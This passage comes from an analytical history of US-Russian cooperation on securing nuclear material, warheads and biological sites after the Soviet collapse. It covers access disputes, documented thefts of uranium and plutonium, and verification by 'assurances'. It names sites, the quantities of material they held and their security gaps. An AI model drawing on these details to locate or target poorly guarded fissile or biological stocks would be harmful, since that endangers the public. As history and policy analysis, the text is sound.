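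| Naval fuel sites | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 252 | 104 | 41% |

The label "weapons laboratories" is misleading because the 73 percent covers the whole complex of ten closed cities, including the assembly plants, and not just Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70.

The overall figure of 41 percent probably makes Russia look more open than it was. Most of Russia's weapons-usable material was in the weapons complex, where a single building might hold several tons. The buildings closed to the Americans together held hundreds of tons. The count also includes only buildings the Americans had identified. Energy Department officials admitted that they did not know how many buildings in the complex needed new systems. Some sites had let their teams see only the outer perimeter.

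The most closely guarded places in the complex were the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads: Avangard at Sarov, Elektrokhimpribor at Lesnoy, the Instrument Making Plant at Trekhgornyy and the START Production Association at Zarechnyy. According to Talmadge, each held thousands or tens of thousands of kilograms of HEU and plutonium. In the winter of 1997–98 Minatom agreed in writing to security work there that would rely on assurances instead of American entry. The two governments then disagreed over access, and by January 2003 work had not begun at any of the four. In 2007, GAO reported that Russia was still keeping the Energy Department out of two sites with "vast amounts of nuclear material".

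Coe and Vaynman's argument about secrets kept in the same place fits these plants well. A visitor inspecting the locks might also learn about warhead components and how quickly Russia could build or dismantle weapons. At Building 116, a visitor could learn much less beyond how easy the uranium would be to steal.

Russian officials also cared about equal treatment. At Mayak, which produced and stored fissile material, they barred Americans from any area comparable to one that Russians had been unable to enter at Hanford, its American counterpart. This suggests that some refusals had little to do with what the areas contained. The Americans might have seen more of Mayak if they had given Russians more access to Hanford.

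Russia could hardly have provided a full inventory of its fissile material, because it was still compiling one. In 2001 only 20 percent of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to a new national database that the Americans were helping to build. Two years later, American agencies disagreed about the total. GAO used an estimate of 600 metric tons, which the Energy Department said was too low, although the figure came from the department's own strategic plan. Minatom could also be vague about its intentions. In May 2000 it gave the Americans a draft plan to remove nuclear material from 60 buildings without saying which ones.

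### Two armed services, two policies

The zero for naval fuel sites is surprising because these were military sites, but the navy had approached the Americans itself. In March 1995 its commander, Admiral Gromov, asked the Kurchatov Institute to organize better protection for naval nuclear fuel and warheads. Harahan puts the stock at about 73 tons of HEU and 4,000 warheads, and says thieves had already taken some fuel. By May 1996 work had begun at Site 49, a storage facility near Murmansk that held Russia's largest stock of fresh naval fuel.

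The navy controlled what became public. It insisted on an American team of only four, and a confidentiality agreement barred anyone from publishing anything about a project without the consent of all the parties. The navy therefore shared a great deal with its former enemy while revealing very little to anyone else. This secrecy would not have stopped the United States from exploiting what it learned, but it spared the navy some embarrassment at home and kept the information from thieves.

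The navy later opened many of its warhead sites too. By January 2003 the Energy Department had improved security at 33 of the 36 sites where the navy had asked for help, including piers where crews loaded missiles onto submarines. Department staff had visited 24 of the 33, and GAO auditors had seen two. The Americans did not ask to enter the bunkers that held the warheads, because they planned few changes there.

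The Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which ran the main warhead stores, was far more secretive. Its commander, General Yevgeny Maslin, worked closely with the Pentagon, and in the late 1990s the two sides built a center at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, to test security equipment and train guards. Maslin wanted a "curtain" between the center and the real stores. Foreigners could see the fences and sensors being tested at Sergiev Posad, but not where the directorate would install them.

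For several years the Pentagon had to plan around this secrecy. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), the directorate would not disclose the number or locations of its stores. It said only that it needed 123 kilometers of fencing for 52 places. The Pentagon bought the fencing and began delivering it in late 1997. In spring 2002 the directorate reported that it had put up 42 kilometers, but did not say where. Harahan writes instead that the directorate asked for fencing at 123 sites, 50 of its own and 73 that it had taken over from the navy, the air force and the missile forces. Both accounts may be right, since one place can contain several sites, but it would be a strange coincidence if 123 were both the number of kilometers and the number of sites.

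The directorate raised the curtain slowly. Apart from visits to two demonstration sites, American access developed in these steps:

- In spring 2001 American contractors supervised work at a store on the Aleysk missile base, where Russia had already disbanded the missile division.
- After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the chief of the General Staff wrote to the American defense secretary and named eight sites where work could begin.
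- In February 2003 the two defense ministries signed an agreement that allowed limited visits to sites where Russia asked for help.
- After the Bratislava summit of February 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia identified all the sites that needed work, and the United States agreed to help at 15 more.

By early 2007 the two American departments reported that they had improved security at 62 warhead sites, counting the navy's.

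It is not obvious what the earlier secrecy protected. Russia refused to say how many storage sites it had, but the Pentagon had its own classified estimate. An official list would have confirmed that estimate, and a visit would have revealed the fence layout and guard positions, which are harder to learn from a distance. Russian officers also had little choice, because the locations were a state secret by law.

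Russia also did not disclose more about the places where warheads were in greater danger. Pentagon officials thought warheads were most vulnerable at rail transfer points, where soldiers moved them between trains and trucks. The directorate told the officials little about these points, and in 2003 the Pentagon still had no plan to protect them.

American officials offered GAO two possible explanations for the difference between the navy and the directorate. The Energy Department sent civilian security experts, while the Pentagon sent military personnel, whom Russian officers may have been less willing to admit. The directorate may also have regarded its stores as legally more sensitive than the navy's working bases. The second explanation is odd militarily, since the bases held weapons ready for use, but it is quite plausible for an organization governed by secrecy rules.

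### Thefts and denials

Poor security had already led to thefts, several of which became public. An engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in dozens of small thefts. Police caught him in October 1992, more or less by chance, while investigating another theft. The institute had not noticed anything missing.

In July 1993 sailors stole about 1.8 kilograms of HEU from a naval fuel store at Andreeva Guba, near the Norwegian border. In November a thief stole fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to around 20 percent, from a naval store at the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. The authorities recovered the material in both cases.

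In 1994 stolen material began to turn up abroad. German police found about 6 grams of plutonium in a garage in Tengen in May and seized less than a gram of HEU in Landshut in June. In August they arrested a man at Munich airport who had flown in from Moscow with about 363 grams of plutonium in his luggage. In December Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU in a parked car in Prague.

None of these hauls was enough for a bomb by the International Atomic Energy Agency's working figures. All the uranium together came to about 10.5 kilograms, less than half of what one weapon needs, and some of it barely qualified as highly enriched. But these were only the cases that police discovered. The Podolsk thefts showed that a Russian site could lose more than a kilogram without noticing, so nobody could rule out other thefts.

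Russian officials responded differently to thefts at home and seizures abroad. Russian courts tried the Podolsk engineer and the naval thieves, and the navy's investigator, Mikhail Kulik, complained publicly that potatoes were better guarded than the fuel. After the Munich seizure, officials in Moscow denied that the plutonium was Russian and suggested that someone had staged the affair to discredit Russia. They had some grounds for suspicion, because German intelligence later turned out to have set up the purchase as a sting, though that does not explain where the plutonium came from.

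Russia could hardly deny a theft when its own police had caught the thief and its courts were trying him. When foreign police made the arrest, Russia could dispute where the material came from. It also had more reason to deny the loss, because admitting it would mean conceding that Russia had failed to protect its neighbors.

These incidents do not fully explain which organizations became more open. Thefts from the navy may have pushed it to ask for help, but Talmadge doubts they were decisive, because arguably more serious thefts at other military and civilian sites had no such lasting effect.

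Officials also said different things to different audiences. In January 1995 Maslin asked the Pentagon for 150 armored containers to protect warheads on trains, and he later recalled that "we were already talking about terrorism then, that those weapons could be stolen." In November 1999 his successor, General Igor Valynkin, opened the center at Sergiev Posad before about 50 journalists. He welcomed American help but insisted that Russia's weapons were secure and would remain so. That year a senior Defense Ministry official said that the greatest threat to the warheads came from insiders who knew the security system.

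These statements are logically compatible, since weapons can be secure today and still face a threat. But a general has a reason to stress the danger when asking for containers and to play it down when speaking to the press.

Some Russian officials publicized a weakness when money was at stake. In March 2003, the head of the Russian commission on chemical weapons destruction said that security at the storage sites was poor and that Russia needed more money to improve it. The Pentagon was then arguing that three of those sites needed no American help because the bombs and spray tanks there were too big and heavy to steal easily and the existing security was good enough. GAO sided with the Russian official. An outsider could not easily tell whether he was being candid or exaggerating to get aid.

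### Biological weapons

Russia was most secretive about biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the convention that bans them, and then it secretly ran the world's largest program to make them, with about 60,000 employees at more than 50 sites. The program left behind a security problem much like the nuclear one. Some perimeter systems were more than 25 years old and beyond repair, and at one former weapons site a lock and a string pressed into wax secured a room of dangerous germs. A thief could also steal a tiny sample and grow more almost anywhere.

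President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and said he was ending it. That September Russia signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain that provided for visits to civilian biological sites and, later, to military ones. Some civilian visits took place, but the Defense Ministry's laboratories stayed closed to visitors. At the start of 2003 the Americans still had no access to four of the ministry's former weapons sites, and Russia had given them no complete list of places that stored dangerous germs.

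Russia probably kept these laboratories closed because opening them would have revealed that it had violated a treaty, as well as exposing a weakness. Its Health Ministry kept Americans out of its five anti-plague institutes, which stored dangerous germs for research. According to Pentagon officials, the ministry feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked for the Soviet weapons program. Such an admission could also have cost Russia American aid. The 1991 law tied that aid to compliance with arms control agreements, and in 2002 Washington held up new Pentagon contracts for eight months because it would not certify that Russia was complying.

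For comparison, Russia had declared 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons at seven sites under a treaty that required it to destroy them, and international inspectors visited regularly. The Pentagon knew where the weapons were, how many there were and how well Russia guarded them. Pentagon officials said they had good access for security work because Russia had already declared the stockpile. The United States questioned whether the declaration was complete, but Russia had no violation left to hide at the sites it had declared.

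A broken treaty cannot fully explain the secrecy. Yeltsin had already admitted to the biological weapons program, and two of its largest former centers let Americans in. Vector, in Siberia, stored smallpox, and Obolensk, near Moscow, kept genetically engineered anthrax. The nuclear assembly plants stayed closed, although security work there would not have revealed a banned program. Nine Russian ministries and other bodies also shared responsibility for the biological sites, so the Pentagon had no one body with which to negotiate a single agreement.

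The pattern makes more sense if Russia judged each visit by how much it would add to what outsiders already knew. Western governments knew about past weapons work at Vector and Obolensk, so letting Americans put up fences there revealed little. A visit to an anti-plague institute might have exposed another site that had broken the treaty. A visit to a military laboratory could have been more damaging still. Russia reportedly continued some research and development on biological weapons in the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the military laboratories were involved, visitors might have found a current violation, which Yeltsin's confession did not cover.

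Access also depended on which ministry owned a site. In 2002 Senator Lugar helped to start talks about joint research with one of the four closed military sites, Kirov-200 at Strizhi. Russia was then transferring the site from the Defense Ministry to the Ministry of Education, and the Pentagon expected to be able to work there once it was civilian. The transfer removed the officers who had kept foreigners out, but it would also have given them time to take away anything they did not want visitors to find.

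## Why Russia accepted American help in the 1990s

In the autumn of 1991, two Soviet officials gave Americans conflicting answers about whether Moscow needed help. Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister for the nuclear industry, visited Washington in October and urged Congress to spend $400 million on dismantling Soviet warheads. He said that new storage alone, for 15,000 warheads, would cost $2 billion. In November, Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the Defense Ministry directorate that secured nuclear weapons, told Americans he doubted that their help was needed. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) records both meetings.

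Mikhailov's view prevailed for a few years, and there are five plausible reasons why:

- Russian officials feared theft for its own sake.
- They could not pay for better security.
- Russia's nuclear deterrent was intact, so weak locks did not invite an American attack.
- The central government was too weak to forbid what the laboratories and the navy wanted.
- Scientists on the two sides had come to trust each other during joint nuclear tests in 1988.

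Most participants mention several of these reasons, and most of those who have told the story are American. *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of Los Alamos staff published in *Los Alamos Science*, ends with the laboratory's director, Siegfried Hecker, hoping to hear the Russian version some day. Hecker published one Russian version much later, in *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev* (2023), which presents interviews from 2014 and 2015 with Ryabev, Minatom's first deputy minister from 1993 to 2002.

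### Fear of theft

The early fears were about the breakup of the Soviet Union. Eduard Shevardnadze, the last Soviet foreign minister, told an American official in October 1991 that worries about losing control of tactical weapons were "in great measure justified". A month later, two Moscow scholars warned Nunn and Lugar that its republics might fight over the arsenal.

Russians soon also began to worry about terrorists and their own staff. "We now need to be concerned about terrorism," a Russian expert said at a 1992 meeting in Moscow, according to *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University. At a planning meeting in Ekaterinburg in July 1993, a Russian asked Paul White of Los Alamos what to do when people could no longer be counted on "to obey the rules," as White recalls in CISAC's *U.S.-Russian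 teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*.

Ryabev gives a similar account from inside Minatom. In the early 1990s a few vetted employees at its research institutes began to steal material, in cases involving "some hundreds of grams". The ministry had to rework its accounting and install detectors to catch people carrying material out. In the same interview Ryabev says Russia never lost any material. He may mean that the police got it all back, but nobody could have known that at sites without a full inventory.

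Russia also had reason to fear Chechen rebels, who plotted acts of nuclear terrorism, according to Tobey's foreword to the timeline. A stolen bomb might have gone off in Moscow as easily as in New York. The first Chechen war may have strengthened support for the security work in 1995, but it cannot explain how the work began, because the war started in December 1994, six months after the laboratories had signed their first security contracts.

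Fear does not easily explain Russian openness, because Russians were afraid well before they were open. Hecker visited both Russian warhead design laboratories in February 1992 and asked how they would find out, within a couple of hours, whether all their plutonium was still there. He got "stony silence". In June 1994, as he passed through the double fence around Arzamas-16 with its director, Vladimir Belugin, he asked how Belugin knew that nobody was taking plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said that it couldn't happen, because the consequences for a thief would be grave. When Hecker kept pressing, Belugin finally said, "It's a problem."

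Russian managers wanted better security because they feared theft. Something else must explain why they accepted American help, since a government that fears theft can secretly buy its own detectors.

### Money

In February 1992 the managers of Chelyabinsk-70 told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that their average employee earned $15 a month. In August 1993 Belugin took Steve Younger of Los Alamos aside, away from security officers, and told him that his staff were not being paid regularly and had no money for their children's medical supplies. If America was not going to help, he said, "we are going to have to do something else." His appeal resembled the threat made by Schelling's man on the porch. Senator Pete Domenici later told the Senate that the United States was driving the Russian scientists into the hands of the Chinese.

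Ryabev disputes that Russia was too poor to guard its material. He says it had enough money for the necessary security "even during the hardest times", and that American aid was "considerable support" but the complex would have survived without it. Some figures support him. Minatom kept its profitable businesses, including uranium enrichment and nuclear power stations, and used part of the profits to support its weapons scientists. In January 1994 a Russian state company agreed to sell the United States uranium from 500 metric tons of HEU for $12 billion over 20 years, an average of $600 million a year. The laboratories' first security projects cost less than $2 million, which a ministry expecting that kind of income could surely have paid.

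Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Belugin was asking for money. Ryabev was advising the head of Rosatom at a time when Moscow was ending the cooperation, and had no reason to make Russia look needy. Conditions at the sites are better evidence than what either man said. In June 1994, Americans visited a reactor at the Kurchatov Institute, where there was a lot of HEU, and found that the guard had no rifle and some of the windows had no bars. The institute was outside Minatom and did not benefit from the ministry's profits, so whatever Russia could afford overall, the money was not reaching the reactor's security.

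How the Americans paid also mattered, perhaps more than how much they paid. Because the formal program favored American suppliers, the Pentagon would not pay Russian workers or buy Russian equipment for the planned storage facility. But American laboratories paid Russian institutes directly for finished work. Under their first scientific contracts, signed in October 1992, Los Alamos paid Arzamas-16 $100,000 to test a large explosive-driven generator and another $100,000 for five smaller ones. It did not trace how the Russians spent the money. Los Alamos benefited too, since it had spent almost $300,000 in the early 1980s just to copy one of the Russian designs.

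Contracts let the Russians accept American money as payment for work, which suited their pride. Alexander Pavlovskii, who designed the smaller generators, told his hosts at Los Alamos that his institute was not interested in welfare.

### What an enemy could do with the knowledge

The arms control treaty of July 1991 left each superpower with about 6,000 strategic warheads, so learning that a Moscow institute had a bad fence brought the United States no closer to being able to disarm Russia. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the exploitation cost was low.

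Mikhailov, who became head of the new Minatom in March 1992, thought in these terms about arms in general. In his memoir, *Ya Yastreb (I Am a "Hawk")* (1993), he argues that for the time being only nuclear parity can guarantee a stable peace, and warns Russia against disarming alone. Better locks on uranium would not have disturbed that parity. But neither Mikhailov nor Ryabev is on record as saying that Russia could be open because its missiles were safe, so that explanation is an inference. Ryabev says only that the scientists "knew where the boundaries lay".

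A conversation from February 1992 provides more direct evidence. Hecker was urging the scientists at Arzamas-16 to apply to the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union and Japan were setting up to pay weapons scientists for civilian work. Belugin and a senior colleague were very negative. They said they didn't mind sharing sensitive subjects with the Americans but would not want to share them with a wider group of countries. Hecker took this as a sign of trust. Their preference would also have made sense without any trust, because the Americans already knew how to build a hydrogen bomb and most of the other countries did not, so the Americans had less to learn from a careless remark about warheads.

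However, the deterrent was just as intact in 1992, when Russian officials would admit nothing. Hecker told Phippen that the Russian government was then very concerned about Americans learning too much. A wish to protect the deterrent would explain why the Defense Ministry later kept its warhead stores closed, but not why the navy opened its missile piers.

### A government that rarely said no

Talmadge thinks Mikhailov was free to approve the laboratories' plans in 1992 and 1993 because the Russian state as a whole was so weak. Ryabev's account of his instructions supports this. He recalls that President Yeltsin gave only very general guidance on warhead safety cooperation, and that it concerned a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Minatom worked out what was needed from that guidance, and specialists at the institutes wrote the details. On the American side, a 1996 presidential directive defined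 the permitted scope of the work much more precisely.

Scientists at the laboratories used this freedom to agree on a detailed plan among themselves, and each group then tried to persuade its own government to accept it. Hecker described the method to Talmadge as "you work your government, we'll work our government". By the time officials saw the plan, people on both sides had committed themselves to it, which made it awkward to refuse. The Russian scientists also brought the FSB into the informal talks early, so that it would be less likely to veto the result.

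But a weak state can also obstruct cooperation. The formal talks dragged partly because Russian agencies had not settled which of them was responsible for nuclear material. The laboratories also still needed Moscow's permission, though it had become easier to get. In 1990, Mikhailov had needed two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy, and many with other people, to bring a few Americans to Arzamas-16 for a day. When Younger telephoned Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist there, in the spring of 1994 to propose joint security work, Ilkaev had to get guidance from Moscow, which took one weekend.

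So the government could still forbid cooperation, and the people involved knew it. Younger remembers Belugin pausing with his pen over the first security contracts, as if thinking about the risk he was taking. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) says that Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, who later commanded the navy, also took "an incredible risk" by letting American laboratory staff into warhead storage sites. But fewer people had to agree than before. Minatom reported directly to the president, and its minister could approve a project almost alone.

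### The tests of 1988

The friendships between American and Soviet scientists began with a dispute over nuclear testing. An unratified treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each superpower accused the other of exceeding the limit. In August and September 1988 they held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole beside the one that held the device, and the speed of the shock wave along the cable gave them a close estimate of the explosion's power. The two sides' results agreed well, and the treaty was ratified in 1990.

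Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical group, told Don Eilers of Los Alamos that he had once sat on a committee that picked American cities as targets, and that it made a big difference now that he could "place faces at those targets". Roth quotes Mikhailov as saying that the real benefit of the experiment was getting to know American nuclear physicists. During the American test, a Soviet scientist suggested to Hecker that the two sides go on to do joint scientific experiments. Hecker set this conversation in a mess hall when he told the story in 1996, and in a steakhouse in 2020. The discrepancy is minor, but much of this history rests on memory.

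Hecker has given the fullest explanation of what the Russian laboratories wanted. They wanted money, but they did not approach him on that basis. They told him that working with Los Alamos would give them credibility with their own government, which they hoped would then fund them. Their directors also needed interesting work to hold their staff together while everything else was "heading downhill". And they wanted to meet their foreign peers, from whom secrecy had separated them for decades. In *Epilogue*, the closing essay of a book by participants from both countries, Hecker argues that joint science built the trust that later made security work possible.

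The Americans had their own motives. Hecker says they were "enormously interested and curious" because they knew so little about the Soviet weapons program, and one of his early arguments for visiting was the chance to learn about it. Max Fowler, a Los Alamos physicist, enjoyed talking to Pavlovskii even though, or perhaps because, each was trying to get information out of the other. Trust grew alongside some mutual spying, which both men seem to have accepted.

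Trust had limits, though, and Hecker's questions about plutonium met with silence more than three years after the joint tests. The tests also did not open the Kurchatov Institute. The Americans' contacts there were people they had met through the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, where both countries worked on safeguards for civilian nuclear material. The scientists who tell this story may also overstate how much scientists mattered.

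### Two sets of talks

From 1992 to 1995 the United States tried to improve Russian nuclear security by two routes, which makes a rough natural experiment.

The formal government-to-government effort began in early 1992 with about $10 million, or 2.5 percent of the first Nunn-Lugar money. The Defense, Energy and State Departments had to agree on every American position, and a senior American official said that significant exchanges with Moscow took place once every few months. Negotiators treated any move away from the opening position as a concession, much as in Cold War arms talks. The Russian negotiators were already unwilling to admit difficulties, and they also suspected American motives.

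The laboratories had wanted to work on security since 1992, but the Energy Department restricted them to pure science. In April 1994, Charles Curtis, the department's new undersecretary, met Hecker, told him to go ahead with the security work, and promised to find the money. The day before, members of Congress had criticized Curtis at a hearing on reported thefts of Russian nuclear material.

| | Formal talks | Laboratories |
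|---|---|---|
| Start of security work | Early 1992 | April 1994 |
| First agreement to improve security at a site | September 1993 | June 1994, about six weeks later |
| Money | About $10 million | Less than $2 million |
| Who could be paid | Mainly American suppliers | Russian institutes as well |
| First results | A low-enriched uranium line at Elektrostal, with almost no theft risk | A demonstration system at Arzamas-16, and Building 116 largely secured by the end of 1994 |

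Fear of theft, lack of money and the nuclear deterrent were much the same on both routes, so they cannot explain the gap between the routes. They may still have been essential, but comparing the two routes cannot show whether they were.

The gap is also a little misleading, because the laboratories had a head start. Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos had joined the formal program in 1992 to design an accounting system for the planned storage facility. Their Russian counterparts were Ilkaev and two colleagues from Arzamas-16, for whom Mullen drew a computerized system on a paper napkin. By the time Curtis gave his approval, the two groups had been discussing the subject for almost two years, so the six weeks went into contracts for ideas they already had.

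Their experience is the best evidence that how the cooperation was organized made a difference. Under the formal program, the same five people made almost no progress on the same subject, and the storage project was suspended in December 1993. A few months later, working directly between laboratories, they had a plan within days. They were no better friends than before, but they no longer had to wait for diplomats, they could pay Russians, and nobody had to officially admit security weaknesses.

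Talmadge shows that the laboratories started at some of the most sensitive sites in Russia rather than at easier ones. By the end of 1996 they were working at nine sites, all with moderate or large amounts of weapons-usable material. The formal program, which by then was under the Energy Department and had more help from laboratory staff, had started work at 17 more sites, most of which held little of this material.

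A dispute in 1995 supports the same conclusion. The two governments decided to write their presidents a joint report on the security of nuclear material. American officials insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plans for the four warhead assembly plants before the Russian scientists had time to persuade their own government. Russian officials promptly struck the plants out, and the scientists needed until the winter of 1997–98 to get back to where they had been.

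Joe Pilat, another member of the Los Alamos round table, thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible as the American one for the slow formal talks. But much of the delay on the laboratory route before April 1994 came from Washington.

### The hawk in the ministry

Mikhailov ran Minatom during both the refusals over Elektrostal and the quick approval of the laboratories' plan. He was a bomb scientist, a close friend of Yeltsin and, by his own description, a hawk. Few Russians could plausibly accuse him of wanting to disarm the country, so other officials could support cooperation with less risk of looking naive or disloyal.

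At a dinner in Moscow in February 1992, he complained to Hecker that the Americans had not followed their promises with action or money. According to Eilers, he felt personally responsible for seeing that every Minatom worker had some support, and American contracts gave a few of them paid work.

He may have helped most by promoting cooperation to other Russian officials. After the February 1995 demonstration at the Kurchatov Institute, he had the display moved to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials from Minatom and other agencies. Arzamas-16 held a demonstration for him in March. Rose Gottemoeller, then responsible for Russia on the White House staff, told Talmadge that the Americans had stopped knocking on Minatom's door, and "suddenly Minatom was knocking on our door".

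The display in Mikhailov's office probably worked because it spared visiting Russian officials embarrassment. In the formal talks, an official had to begin by admitting that Russia could not secure its plutonium, but in the office he could look at a working system and say he wanted one too. Half of the equipment at Arzamas-16 was Russian, so officials could also see the system there as a Russian achievement.

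If Mikhailov had opposed the work, the closed cities would almost certainly have stayed shut. The work at Building 116 might have gone ahead anyway, since the Kurchatov Institute did not answer to him, but far fewer Russian officials would have heard about it.

### Kazakhstan's uranium

Kazakhstan disclosed a similar weakness in 1993 under very different conditions. Vitaly Mette, who ran a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, offered to sell Andy Weber, an American diplomat, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That was enough for 24 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's working figure. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* says the uranium was left over from a submarine project that had ended in 1981, and that Moscow had apparently forgotten it. Tirpak's *Project Sapphire* describes the plant as "ill-protected".

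Washington was not interested in the offer at first. Janet Bogue, another American diplomat, recalled in an oral history for ADST, which records diplomats' memories, that officials there did not believe the material could be highly enriched. Her team sent back samples that proved it was. In November 1994, according to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova 2022), trucks carried the uranium to the airport at three in the morning, sliding on black ice. American military planes then flew it out for storage in Tennessee. The uranium totaled more than half a ton, according to declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2014).

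Accounts differ on who began the project. According to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, Mette, who later became a deputy prime minister, said President Nursultan Nazarbayev had initiated it with Russia's full knowledge. The aim was to keep the uranium from terrorists and from nearby countries that might want a bomb. Both versions could be true if Mette sounded out Weber for the president, though if Moscow had forgotten the uranium, someone must have reminded Russian officials about it.

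Kazakhstan did not want to be a nuclear power. Nazarbayev had closed the Soviet test site there in August 1991, and in December 1993 the parliament voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the same day Kazakhstan signed its own agreement for Nunn-Lugar aid, with a first pledge of $85 million. Kazakhstan therefore lost little by giving up the uranium, and it stood to gain from American goodwill.

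The case shows that a state can reveal such a weakness without old friendships between bomb scientists. Diplomats handled the approach and the negotiations successfully, so formal talks between governments can succeed. Such talks went badly in Russia partly because Russia meant to keep its material and the secrets stored around it.

Kazakhstan also did not need a deterrent to make the disclosure safe, because once the uranium was in Tennessee, nobody could exploit the news that its old store had been poorly guarded. The danger was greatest in the year or so before that, when Bogue remembered needing secrecy in case somebody seized the uranium or started bidding for it. But Kazakhstan is only a partial test of openness toward a rival, because it had just become independent and had much less reason than Russia to see the United States as a rival.

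### What Russia could not have done without

Russia almost certainly would not have accepted American help with nuclear security if it had not feared theft. Hecker believed that the threat from insiders finally persuaded the Russians to work on security. They could have had everything else they wanted from Los Alamos, including money and prestige, by doing physics instead.

A shortage of money was probably also necessary for Russia to accept American help, despite what Ryabev said. If Moscow had been funding the institutes properly, their directors could have bought detectors in Russia and avoided the risk that worried Belugin. Even if the Russian state could have paid, it wasn't doing so at the sites with the weakest security.

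Russia also needed some assurance that the Americans could do little harm with what they saw. Its nuclear deterrent gave it that assurance, as the removal of the uranium did for Kazakhstan. The evidence for this reason is thinner, because it consists mostly of what Russians did and did not show the Americans. Still, it is hard to imagine Mikhailov agreeing to the visits if he had thought they would upset nuclear parity.

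The weakness of the central state helped, but it was not essential. The laboratories needed approval from someone powerful. In 1994 that person happened to be Mikhailov, and few officials could overrule him. A strong government that wanted the work done could also have given approval.

The friendships formed in 1988 also helped a great deal, though they were not essential. By the end of 1993 Russia feared theft, was short of money and still had its nuclear deterrent, yet two years of talks had only produced an agreement to protect uranium that was not worth stealing. Officials still needed to be able to admit the problem in private to people who would not use the admission against them. Arzamas-16 had met such people through the joint tests. The Kurchatov Institute met them through contacts in Vienna, and later put the navy in touch with them.

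## How Americans helped at sites they could not enter

By 1995 the American laboratories had willing partners in Russia's closed cities, but Russian law still kept the Americans out of the most sensitive buildings. Anyone who pays for a security system wants to know whether the building needed it, whether workers installed it properly, and whether the staff use and maintain it. But the owner of a nuclear weapons plant wants to hide its weapon designs, the size of its stocks and its guards' routines.

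When the Americans pay for security at a Russian nuclear site, most good answers to their questions reveal a Russian secret. For example, an engineer setting up an exit detector to catch a worker carrying out plutonium needs to know the smallest piece worth stealing, and in a warhead plant that piece may be a weapon part. Somebody also has to count the containers to check that new storage racks hold everything they should, and watch the guards to find out whether they respond to an alarm.

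### Records in place of a visit

Russia's state secrets law of July 1993, as Talmadge describes it, covered the design, construction, operation and security of facilities in the weapons complex, as well as the materials used in weapons. A Russian laboratory director could not waive it for a colleague from Los Alamos, even if they had a good relationship.

With the Energy Department's permission, American scientists worked out a substitute with their Russian colleagues, which they called assurances. Russian staff would install the equipment in the closed buildings, and the Americans would receive:

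- certificates in which Russian officials vouched for the work
- technical reports on it from the institutes concerned
- photographs and videotape of the equipment in use
- anything else the two teams had agreed on for that site

Talmadge says that assurances complied with the letter of the law, although the law protected information as well as buildings and even a photograph of a new alarm panel might seem to break it. Presumably they complied because Russian officials could vet each picture before it left the site.

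The laboratories agreed on the general idea in the autumn of 1995, after fairly short talks. They then had to decide what would count as enough evidence for a particular vault. The project leaders at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 settled this after a great deal of effort, much of it spent winning each other's trust, and work began in some of the most vulnerable buildings at both laboratories. At the Mayak complex, where the formal government program was in charge, there was no agreement on a similar system.

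The four warhead assembly plants were to come next. In the winter of 1997–98, the Energy Department and Minatom committed in writing to using assurances there, and the department asked Congress for extra money for the plants. The department turned against assurances in 1999, before any work had started.

### What a videotape can prove

In September 1999 the Energy Department's inspector general listed ways to judge security work that Americans could not see. The table compares these methods, as Talmadge reports them, with the payer's four questions. The gaps in the last column are not from the audit.

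| Question | Evidence without a visit | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the building need the system? | Descriptions, drawings, talks with staff, comparison with similar American plants | Whether the material is really there |
| Did workers install it properly? | Photographs, videotape, certificates | Which building the pictures show, and what is out of frame |
| Do the staff use it? | Operating data from the equipment | Whether guards act on an alarm |
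| Do they maintain it? | The same data, if the site keeps sending them | What has gone wrong if the data stop |

The auditors concluded that without entry the department had less assurance on all four points. But some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A certificate is easy to sign, and by Grossman's reasoning a claim that nobody can check is weak evidence. A videotape is harder to fake, though a site could film one well-equipped room and leave the next one bare. Months of operating data are harder still to fake, because they must look like records from a real building with people going in and out.

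The Russian laboratories also had little reason to cheat in this way. A director who sold the cameras would weaken the security of his own vault and be blamed for any theft. Neglect was probably a bigger risk than fraud, and a videotape made in the week of installation could not show the condition of the equipment three years later.

Visits have limits too, because a visitor sees the building on one day, after the staff have had time to tidy up. The naval program put less emphasis on formal inspection, even though the navy let Americans in. Experts from both countries assessed each site together before and after the work. An observer whom Talmadge quotes thought the information Russian colleagues volunteered would probably make up for the lack of strict inspections.

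Weak evidence that an upgrade will work can still justify funding it if the site holds enough material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder is 95 percent sure an upgrade will work at an institute it can enter and only 60 percent sure at a warhead plant it cannot. If the plant holds ten times as much material, and the cost and the risk of theft are otherwise the same, the expected benefit is about six times as large at the plant. An official who has to explain a failure to Congress may still prefer the institute. Some people at the Energy Department worried that one damning GAO report could end the whole program.

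### The store at Mayak

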